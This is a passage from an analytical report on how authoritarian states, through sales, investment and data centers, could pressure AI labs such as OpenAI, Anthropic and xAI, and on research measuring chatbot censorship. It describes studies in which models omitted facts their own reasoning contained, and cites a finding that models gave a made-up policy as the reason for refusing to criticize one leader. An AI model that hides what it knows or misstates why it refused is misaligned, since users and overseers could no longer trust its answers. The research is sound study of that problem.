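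OpenAI has since expanded its business in the Emirates, but the announcements concern where models run and which tasks they do. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* describes an option that lets companies, public bodies and universities have their requests processed on chips in the country. Only the United States and Europe had this option before. In the Emirates it works only with GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 family. It keeps prompts and responses in the country, which meets a common legal requirement, but it doesn't by itself change what the model answers.

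In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI covering government services, energy, investment and education. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that the emirate was also starting a pilot on food imports, in which AI helps with regulatory checks and officials make the final decision on each application. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official says the partnership began early in the year. The version for government use came to light at about the same time, but that doesn't show that the two projects are the same.

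There is no public sign that OpenAI has released a version with the monarchy's political outlook. It may have dropped that part, delivered it quietly or never agreed to it. Outsiders can't check by questioning this chatbot, because only officials could log in. The education agreement may be easier to monitor, since students and their parents would see the answers.

### Apple borrows a Chinese model

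Apple, which has far more at stake in China than OpenAI has in the Emirates, will instead use a Chinese partner's model for many requests there. Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and computers, in June 2024 and launched it in the United States that October. In China, foreign AI tools face strict filtering requirements and must use domestically approved models, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. In February 2025, Apple reached an agreement with the Chinese company Alibaba to use its Qwen models.

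Getting permission took much longer. Apple needed two clearances, and each gave officials a chance to delay the launch. In March 2026 the features appeared on Chinese devices by accident, before officials had approved them. On July 15 China's internet regulator added Apple's service to its list of approved providers. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) describes this listing as a requirement for any company offering generative AI to the public there. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the second clearance came in October, when the industry ministry granted permits for iPhones using two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang.

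Apple released a test version of its Apple Intelligence features for China to developers on November 4. As of December 2, the public release was still due that month with the iOS 27.3 update, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). Chinese users will get translation, photo editing, summaries and some writing tools, but not Apple's image generator, Image Playground, or Siri AI, the more advanced assistant it introduced in 2026.

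According to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), a state media report based on the companies' announcements, Apple's assistant Siri can pass requests that call for broader knowledge to Qwen. The phone asks permission first, and users can decline or leave the Qwen integration off. Alibaba promised not to train its models on these requests.

A user in Shanghai who asked about deaths in June 1989 could therefore expect whatever answer Qwen is allowed to give. The user can see from the permission request which company's model will respond, but not what that model leaves out. Chinese rules may also restrict Apple's own models. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence is one step closer to launching in China* cites a February 2025 report that Alibaba would be able to alter Apple Intelligence's output to meet censorship requirements.

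Using a separate model benefits users outside China because Qwen's restrictions don't enter the models that Apple uses in other countries. It also delayed Apple's AI features by more than two years in one of its largest markets. The separation hasn't always matched where people live, since Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones bought in mainland China even when their owners took them abroad.

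The arrangement also shifts much of the responsibility for censorship from Apple to Alibaba, which trains Qwen to satisfy Chinese regulators. Apple doesn't have to teach its own model what to avoid saying about Tiananmen. Users in China get a censored answer either way, but Apple's engineers don't acquire tools and habits that another government could ask them to use elsewhere.

### Tests of Western chatbots

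In June 2025, the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, published a widely reported comparison of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers connected from the United States and asked each chatbot about subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, in English and in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They opened a new conversation for each prompt. The researchers concluded that all five sometimes gave answers that reflected Chinese censorship or propaganda.

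When the think tank asked in English what happened on June 4, 1989, only Grok stated plainly that the military had killed unarmed civilians. In Chinese, only ChatGPT called the event a massacre. Copilot and DeepSeek called it the "June Fourth Incident," which the think tank treated as a euphemism favored by Beijing. Using the phrase is weak evidence of censorship, because it is also common in Taiwan and Hong Kong and is the title of the Chinese Wikipedia article. A better test is whether the answer mentions the deaths.

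The think tank also judged that Copilot was more likely than the other American chatbots to present official Chinese claims as true. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so if it really was more deferential than ChatGPT, the text those models learned from can't be the only cause. Microsoft must have added something, such as instructions, filters, further training or web pages found through its search engine, Bing, which has also had censorship problems. Microsoft does business in China, whereas OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there.

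In a small comparison, chance can easily look like a pattern, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot leaves out the killings in one answer out of five, a researcher who asks once will miss the problem 80 percent of the time, but asking 20 times reduces that to about 1 percent (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). Repeating questions matters even more in a study that ranks companies.

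There is much better evidence that state media affect models through their training data. In 2025, Hannah Waight, Margaret Roberts, Brandon Stewart and colleagues reported a series of studies that trace text from its source to models' answers. In a large open collection of Chinese web pages used to train language models, about 1.6 percent of the documents overlapped substantially with state media articles or with reports that the authorities had scripted for newspapers. Commercial models also completed distinctive propaganda phrases from memory much more often than phrases from other documents.

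The team then further trained a model with public weights on Chinese state media, and it began to give more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions. Because this was an experiment, it shows that the text itself can cause the slant, apart from any general difference between Chinese and English speakers. Commercial models also gave more favorable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English, including questions that real users had asked. Across countries, the researchers found that models tended to give more favorable answers about governments in the languages of places with little media freedom.

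Those results don't show how much of any one company's slant comes from state media. A developer may weaken the effect by removing low-quality pages before training or by rewarding balanced answers afterward. It may also accidentally strengthen the effect if its Chinese-speaking graders share the assumptions of the media they grew up with.

In a 2025 study, Mohamed Ahmed, Jeffrey Knockel and Rachel Greenstadt compared AI models' answers to prompts in simplified Chinese characters with answers to prompts in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They found more signs of censorship in the answers to simplified prompts. Comparing the scripts separates censorship from language differences better than comparing Chinese with English, because the two scripts record much the same language but mostly appear on websites under different governments. The difference in answers could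 still be deliberate, since a company could treat simplified characters as a sign that a user is in China.

Companies have replaced most of the models in these studies. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The exact rates are out of date, but the mechanism probably still applies, because developers still train on text from the web and Chinese censors still decide what stays online in China.

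### Chinese models as a comparison

Chinese law requires developers to censor their models, so their products show what deliberate restriction looks like. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to several Chinese and American models, in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3 percent.

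When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contained more errors. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. This error could come from censorship or from a lack of knowledge. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt the answer.

Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones even when they answered in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause of these refusals, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones in English. This points to choices that the developers made after the initial training.

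Refusals are also only the easiest form of censorship to count, and a study that counted nothing else would treat a model that changed the subject as uncensored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty in both languages and found "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, as well as "soft" censorship, an evasive or deflecting answer.

Researchers have looked more closely at DeepSeek's R1 because they can download it. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the model on local computers, bypassing the company's filters. It used one language model to write 30 ordinary questions about each sensitive subject and another to label the answers as censored or not. R1 still censored its answers, in several languages, and models that other developers had trained on R1's output inherited the behavior. The restriction was therefore in both the model's weights and the filter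 that produced DeepSeek's error messages.

R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compared the reasoning with the answers and found that sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In those cases the model had the information, so a gap in the training data can't explain the omission.

A newer method looks for the slant inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searches for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to a theme) that one model has and another lacks. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in versions of Qwen and DeepSeek, then tested how that feature affected the models' answers to 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and the origins of the coronavirus. It also found a feature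 for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. No American law requires that, so a model can take on its home country's outlook without being ordered to.

### Training data, law or money?

A slanted answer can come from the text the model was trained on, a law the company is obeying, or the company's wish to protect its business. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing some factors and holding others constant.

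| What researchers compare | What a difference suggests | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in two languages | Censored or one-sided training data | Post-training that treats the languages differently |
| The same weights on a local computer and through the company's service | A filter or standing instructions | Either law or money as the reason |
| The same service from two countries | Restrictions based on location | Either law or money as the reason |
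| One model before and after post-training | The developer's choices or its graders' habits | Any particular motive |

These comparisons distinguish the effects of training data from those of a company's later changes fairly well, but they reveal little about whether the company made those changes to obey the law or to protect its sales. A company usually obeys a censorship law because it wants to keep selling in the country, so both motives lead to the same answer from the model. OpenAI's planned notices would help a little. If ChatGPT cites a law when it omits something in the UAE, a lawyer can check whether the law requires the omission. Any omission beyond what the law requires would need another explanation.

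The two motives are easier to distinguish where Chinese law doesn't apply, such as when an American chatbot answers a user in Toronto. If the chatbot omits the death toll, the reason could be training data, a technical mistake or a commercial choice. Researchers could test whether the omission also occurs in English, whether competitors trained on similar text share it, and whether it is worse at companies with more business in China. The American Security Project's result for Copilot comes closest to such evidence, but it is weak.

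There are also too few AI companies for a comparison across them to isolate the effect of Chinese revenue. Six labs with different Chinese revenue would also differ in their training text, graders and search engines, and any of these could explain differences in their models' answers. Following one company over time works better. If its model's answers about a government became gentler soon after a large contract, while its answers about similar governments stayed the same, the change would be hard to attribute to training data. Researchers would need to have saved the earlier answers, because companies retire old models, often within a year or two.

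No published test of that kind shows that a Western lab changed a model's answers to protect its revenue. The tests would probably have missed a subtle case, since most of their questions were about China, where the leading American labs don't offer their chatbots. The commercial motive should be stronger in countries where those labs have customers, investors and data centers, such as the Gulf states, but researchers have tested far fewer questions about those states' rulers.

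## How exposed the frontier labs are

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing can't cut off their sales there as it did with H&M's. Their exposure is mostly in the Persian Gulf, where governments have bought shares in both companies. Abu Dhabi, the UAE's largest emirate, is also an OpenAI customer and the site of a very large data center that OpenAI will use.

Abu Dhabi invests in AI mainly through MGX, a company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority, another sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's main link so far is to xAI, through Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's Public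 Investment Fund.

The table shows what each lab or its parent company has within reach of authoritarian governments.

| Lab | Sales | State capital | Computing power | Local operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abu Dhabi's government, oil company and sovereign fund; amounts not disclosed | MGX; size not disclosed | 1 gigawatt planned in Abu Dhabi | Processing inside the UAE; regional sales staff |
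| Anthropic | Part of the third of 2025 revenue earned outside the US | MGX and QIA; probably small stakes | None publicly known in the Gulf | None publicly known in the Gulf |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok in Saudi Arabia; amount not disclosed | MGX, QIA and Humain | 500 megawatts planned in Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed |
| Google | Chinese advertisers and Gulf cloud customers; amounts not disclosed | Only through the stock market | Cloud data centers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Offices in China and the Gulf |
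| Microsoft | China, about 1.5 percent of revenue in 2024 | Only through the stock market | Data centers in the UAE and Qatar | Researchers and engineers in China |
| Meta | Chinese advertisers, about 11 percent of revenue in 2024 | Only through the stock market | None publicly known | Office in Dubai |

An outsider can usually learn that a fund invested or that a ministry signed a contract, but most of the amounts are not public.

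The table also leaves out India, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy. India is one of the largest markets for both ChatGPT and Claude, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there. In late 2025, Google announced that it would invest $15 billion in the country, and Microsoft $17.5 billion. Companies can challenge the Indian government in court, as X did over orders to remove posts, but X lost in September 2025. If the courts are too weak a check on the government, most of these labs are considerably more exposed than the table suggests.

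### OpenAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as one of the four initial funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. The size of its stake in OpenAI isn't public, but other investors have provided far more. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By comparison, MGX is targeting total assets of more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026).

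The data center could give Abu Dhabi more influence than the shares do. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published in May 2025, describes a computing cluster that would draw one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the site, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that the full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion and provide as much computing power as about two million Nvidia H100 chips, probably by early 2028. It expects G42 to own the chips and OpenAI to use them. If the two companies fell out, OpenAI would lose little capital, but G42 would control machines that OpenAI's customers relied on.

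It's unclear how much of the site is running. Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, 2026, lists no working capacity and projects that the first two buildings will open around December 1, but its latest satellite image is a year older than the update. tbreak reported that the site was starting to come online in phases.

A war began in the region after Epoch AI's image was taken. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video. OpenAI's cluster is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Emirati officials are now likely to spread the later phases around the country, and are considering air defenses and underground buildings. G42 told Reuters work was progressing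 as planned. If the site opens, OpenAI will depend on the Emirati government to defend it as well as to license and power it.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing power in 2025. The first stage in Abu Dhabi would have increased that by about a tenth, and the full site by about half. OpenAI is building much more in the United States, so Abu Dhabi should make up a smaller share of the total in 2028 than it would have in 2025.

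OpenAI has also presented the site mainly as a way to serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. If OpenAI lost the site, those users might get slower service, but it could still train its next model elsewhere. It would depend much more on Abu Dhabi if it began training its main models there.

Abu Dhabi would also lose a lot from such a dispute. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American chips and other technology. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) puts the chip allowance at 500,000 H100s a year for G42, while Epoch AI infers that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of the newest chips. Even at 500,000 H100s a year, filling the site to Epoch AI's projected capacity would take about four years. The UAE will therefore need Washington's approval for years, and could lose it by mistreating an American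 lab.

On November 2, 2026, Abu Dhabi signed the four agreements with OpenAI. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, identifies the customers besides the government. The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, and Mubadala will use them to find investments and assess risks. G42's subsidiary Inception42 signed a five-year agreement to help OpenAI bring its models to government, businesses and schools. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Inception42 and OpenAI will also build products together for large Emirati organizations.

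Nobody has published what these contracts are worth, and they may be small next to OpenAI's total revenue. But the same state or companies close to it now own part of OpenAI, buy its products, help sell them and are building it a data center. Suppose the ADNOC contract earned OpenAI $50 million a year and an official threatened to cancel it over something ChatGPT wrote about the ruling family. OpenAI could easily do without the money, but it would also have to consider whether the dispute might delay the data center or end the work with Inception42. In the earlier formula, L would be the profit from the whole relationship.

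Processing requests in the UAE also puts a copy of a model's weights within the government's reach. OpenAI launched the service with only GPT-5.2, so anyone who copied the weights would have got an older model. That protection will weaken if Emirati customers persuade OpenAI to offer its best models locally.

### Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a September news item on an earlier version of the prospectus, reports that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The share from authoritarian markets must be much lower, because that third also includes Britain, Japan and every other foreign democracy. If a tenth of Anthropic's foreign revenue came from authoritarian markets, those markets would provide about 3 percent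 of its total revenue.

About 47 percent of Anthropic's sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google. In some countries, the government could therefore pressure the distributor instead of Anthropic, and the distributor might have a larger business there to protect.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to threats to its business. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the threats that concern China, most of which are about what the American government might do. Anthropic warns that the American government could further restrict its dealings with customers linked to China, and that the Chinese government could respond with limits on American models. Anthropic also cites a Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, that restricts the data it may give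 to investors, suppliers and employees with certain Chinese connections. The rule doesn't name the UAE or Qatar as countries of concern.

Anthropic also warns that a conflict or blockade around Taiwan could disrupt supplies of advanced chips for years. All the American labs share this exposure to Beijing, because Taiwanese factories make most of the chips they use. But it gives Beijing little leverage over what any one lab does. A blockade would badly damage China's own economy, so a threat to start one over a chatbot's answers would not be credible.

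QIA has invested in Anthropic three times, as Darasha reported for the business site Zawya. It joined a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round in May. MGX joined both 2026 rounds and was one of the lead investors in February. Shortly before the February round closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so $1 billion bought about 0.1 percent of the company.

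According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders will control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most questions put to shareholders after the listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, will elect a majority of the board. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class N shares carry none. Most Class N holders are business partners.

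The Gulf funds might therefore have votes, depending on which shares they hold, but an investor with 0.1 percent of the company would cast less than 0.1 percent of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Abu Dhabi couldn't win a vote at Anthropic unless the people who run the company already agreed with it.

### xAI

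xAI has closer ties to Saudi Arabia than any other lab in the table. It inherited Saudi shareholders in 2025 when it merged with X, because Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company, Kingdom Holding, had kept their shares when Elon Musk bought Twitter. That November, xAI and Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia and for making Grok available across the kingdom. Humain later said it had invested $3 billion in xAI.

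SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI in February 2026. That spring it was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, at which Humain's $3 billion stake would be less than 0.2 percent of the combined company. As with OpenAI, the computing power could matter more than the shares. Humain's influence will depend on how much of the data center xAI comes to need.

Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors in a prospectus that investigations into sexualized images people had made with Grok could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past." The warning was mainly about these investigations rather than dependence on authoritarian markets. Many of the investigations are in democracies, including Ireland, Britain, Canada and Brazil.

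Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexualized images it had produced. That month xAI said it had added measures to stop requests for such images of real people, although Reuters found in February that Grok was still producing some. Several governments were pressing xAI at once, so it's hard to say which mattered most, but the threat of losing customers seems to have moved the company toward a safer product.

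Governments can use the same threat to protect their leaders from criticism. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers after officials complained that they insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkish officials could also threaten a different part of the company, since SpaceX needs each country's permission to sell its satellite internet service, Starlink, there. Reuters couldn't establish whether the market losses in the prospectus would affect all of SpaceX or only xAI.

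Musk has a further reason to care about Beijing because he also runs Tesla, which makes cars in Shanghai and earned about a fifth of its 2024 revenue in China. Tesla is a separate company, so its Chinese sales don't count as SpaceX revenue, but Musk would know what a dispute over Grok could cost him.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for their AI models out of much larger businesses. A government that dislikes a model's answer can therefore threaten sales unrelated to AI, just as China could threaten Apple's phone sales when Apple began making television programs.

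Meta has the largest known dependence of the three because it sells advertising to Chinese companies. Beijing could reduce that revenue by discouraging exporters from advertising on Facebook, but this would hurt the exporters too. There is no public evidence that the money has influenced Meta's AI models' answers about China. Google also sells advertising to Chinese companies seeking customers abroad, but it doesn't publish how much it earns from them.

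Google stores data in the Gulf as well as selling there. In 2023 it opened groups of cloud data centers in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Human rights organizations had asked it to drop the Saudi plan because the government might get access to people's information. In 2024 Google agreed with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund to build an AI center in the kingdom.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that China provided about 1.5 percent of the company's revenue. Revenue understates the exposure, since Microsoft also employs researchers and engineers there, including some who work on Bing. In the UAE, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Smith joined G42's board. In November 2025, Microsoft said its spending in the country would reach $15.2 billion over the seven years to 2029. That is about $2.2 billion a year, compared with the $80 billion it planned to spend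 on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year alone. Microsoft could afford to lose its Emirati business, though its executives would have to explain the loss to shareholders.

### Amodei's message about Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 and cited national security. That same year, a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In July 2025, WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

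According to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier." He acknowledged that accepting the money would enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

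He also blamed Washington for allowing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by moving closer to Gulf governments. If every lab had refused the money, none would have fallen behind as a result. Since others were taking it, Anthropic would put itself at a disadvantage by refusing, and the Gulf states could still invest in its rivals.

This is a reasonable account of the competition, but it justifies taking the money only if the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than with a competitor in its place. Anthropic's executives have an obvious interest in believing that, and any other lab could make the same argument about itself.

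Amodei proposed that the investments be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial," so that they gave the investors no leverage. Tangermann reports in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei also opposed building data centers in the region, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments such important hardware. He was happy to sell Claude there as long as Anthropic enforced its rules on acceptable use. He distinguished between letting a government share in the profits and giving it control over the technology. OpenAI, with its Abu Dhabi site, has accepted a risk that Amodei wanted to avoid.

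He also admitted that the limits might not hold. He wrote that investors could gain "some soft power" through the implicit promise of money in later rounds, which could make their other requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to some of those requests to get the largest investments.

Critics replied that the company was applying its principles selectively. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) noted that the paper didn't mention the company's Emirati investor. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the publication that Abu Dhabi, like China, uses AI surveillance extensively. He thought the investment made Anthropic's case against authoritarian governments look more cynical than sincere, although he generally supports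 its call for limits on chip exports to China.

The Intercept also found in public internet records that G42 and MGX had configured their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. The records don show what anyone did with that access. But Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both companies, so Abu Dhabi may be getting use of the technology as well as a financial return.

The critics have a strong case that Anthropic is inconsistent. It treats Chinese ownership of a customer as a security risk in itself, yet accepts MGX, an Emirati state fund, as a part-owner. Its executives can answer that an owner with a tiny stake can't order anyone to hand over a model, whereas Beijing can compel a Chinese company to cooperate. That answer addresses the security risk but not the money Abu Dhabi makes if Anthropic's shares rise. The two sides are closer on influence than they seem, since The Intercept itself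 judged that MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited.

### Whether a minority stake gives leverage

A fund that owns a fraction of 1 percent of a lab gets little leverage from those shares. If it sold $1 billion of shares in a $965 billion company in protest, other investors would soon buy them. As Amodei saw, the fund's leverage comes almost entirely from the money it might invest next.

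Suppose a fund planned to provide $2 billion of a $65 billion round and then pulled out. If other investors bought its share at the same price, the lab would lose nothing. If the withdrawal made them nervous and the lab had to sell all the new shares for 1 percent less, its existing owners would lose about $650 million. A lab might make a modest concession to avoid that loss.

Anthropic needed outside money much less in late 2026 than it did when Amodei wrote his message. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its business also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, and a successful listing would give it another source of capital. A government would have little leverage over the company by threatening to withhold a few hundred million dollars.

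But Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times what it has in hand. It expects future customers to cover most of this. If its growth slowed and stock market investors became cautious at the same time, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a state fund that could provide a large sum quickly.

Managers may also try to keep a wealthy investor friendly without being asked. A lab that hopes for another investment could decide not to test its models on questions about Gulf rulers, or give a lower priority to a report on Emirati surveillance. Outsiders would not learn of these decisions, just as they never hear about most films that studios turn down.

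Nobody has publicly shown that a Gulf investor asked a lab to change a model, a publication or a safety decision. In the closest known case, the version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, the UAE reportedly made its wishes known as a customer. On present evidence, a small stake gives a government little leverage by itself. Such a stake matters more when the same government also controls the lab's computing power and local contracts, so OpenAI is more exposed to Abu Dhabi than Anthropic is.

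### Pressure from Washington

The American government put far more pressure on Anthropic in 2026 than any Gulf investor is known to have put on a lab. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In June, Zhou reports, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The United States provided about two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so the company can't simply leave. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company's prospectus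 warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. But Anthropic could refuse the government's demand and sue. According to Nolan, a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It may still lose, but it has argued its case in public before judges who have ruled both for and against the government, which no lab could count on doing in Abu Dhabi or Beijing.

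## Warning signs that a lab is giving way

Anthropic's dispute with Washington became public because the company refused a demand and sued. A lab that gave way to a foreign government would have no reason to announce it, so employees and outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs. Some are structural and show that a government is gaining leverage over a lab, while others are behavioral and suggest that the lab may already be responding to that leverage.

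Nobody has tested how well these signs predict concessions. They come from cases that became known, and some companies showed a structural sign without giving way. The NBA had several hundred million dollars at stake in China and still refused to fire Daryl Morey. Each sign also has innocent explanations, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a lab has given way.

### Signs of growing leverage

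**One state provides a rising share of growth.** Chinese advertisers provided about 11 percent of Meta's revenue in 2024 but about 23 percent of its growth since 2022. Managers who have promised investors growth may protect such a market more than its size suggests. American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of revenue, counting a foreign government as one customer. But a state could provide 4 percent of a lab's revenue and a fifth of its growth without the lab having to disclose it under that rule. Fast growth in sales to a state may only reflect a low starting point. A lab that earns tens of billions of dollars could do without sales that had grown from $10 million to $50 million.

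**The lab can't quickly move its computing power.** The V&A cut a map from a catalog when its staff thought it was too late to print in Europe. A lab would face the same problem if it needed a foreign data center to meet a launch date. Outsiders can see how big a site is, but employees are more likely to know whether the lab has tested moving the work elsewhere. A large site may exist only to give nearby users faster service, and the host government gains little leverage from it if other sites could take over the work within days.

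**One official is customer, investor and regulator.** Chinese officials approve foreign films and choose their release dates, and state companies distribute them, so a studio that offends one of these bodies risks trouble with the others. OpenAI faces something similar in Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon holds both government and business posts.

Abu Dhabi signed its November 2026 agreements with OpenAI after its crown prince, who chairs its Executive Council, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (The National, 2026). *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) reports that the state oil company will be the first in its sector to adopt the technology. That makes it a showcase customer. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*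 (Lee, 2026) adds that funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

In a small monarchy, a few people hold most of the senior posts, so almost any large deal involves them. An employee could check whether the lab can end one contract without affecting the others, and whether officials brought up the investment while negotiating a sale.

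**The government can seize local staff or data.** Chinese police detained Mintz's employees, and security officers questioned a Sheffield Hallam employee for two hours. Job advertisements show where a lab is hiring, and product announcements show where it stores data. Local storage alone is a weak sign, because OpenAI offers it in Europe too. The more important questions are who holds the encryption keys and whether local employees can see data about users in other countries, as Zoom's could.

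### Signs in a lab's behavior

**Versions for different countries differ without explanation.** The American version of Bing once offered no suggestions for "june fourth," though the Canadian version did. A chatbot might likewise answer a question about a ruler for users in one country and avoid it for users in another. But the answers may differ for an ordinary technical reason, because the two versions run on different models. OpenAI's service inside the UAE, for example, launched with an older model.

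**The lab omits information without telling users.** In 2006, Google told Chinese users when it had removed search results, which Yahoo at first did not do. OpenAI has promised similar notices in its consumer products, so it would break its own rule if it omitted information to comply with a law and didn't tell users. A researcher can rule out brevity or ignorance by asking the model directly for the missing fact. The model's own explanation for an omission is poor evidence. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models sometimes cited a general policy against criticizing leaders when refusing to criticize one, then criticized others on request.

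**Managers discourage staff from speaking about one country.** Blizzard punished a player and two commentators over Hong Kong without any known request to do so. At a lab, employees might learn that posts or papers about one country's government need extra approval. The lab may have a good reason, such as protecting colleagues who live in that country, or the rule may cover every government. An employee can ask which countries the rule covers and who requested it.

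**Managers overrule safety staff to protect one market's revenue.** Meta disbanded its team fighting Chinese ad fraud after the team had halved the share of revenue from banned ads. A lab might similarly let a reseller keep its access after repeated abuse. Managers may instead reject a safety measure because it blocks too many honest customers. To tell which reason applies, an employee could check whether the lab uses the same measure in countries where it would cost less revenue.

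**Public positions change around the time of a deal.** The WTA demanded an investigation into Peng Shuai's case, then returned to China without one. Anthropic had refused Saudi money, but shortly before it named Qatar's fund as an investor, Amodei told employees that it would seek other Gulf money. Companies also change their minds when circumstances change, so a stronger sign would be a lab that softened its position on one government but not on similar governments with which it had no deal.

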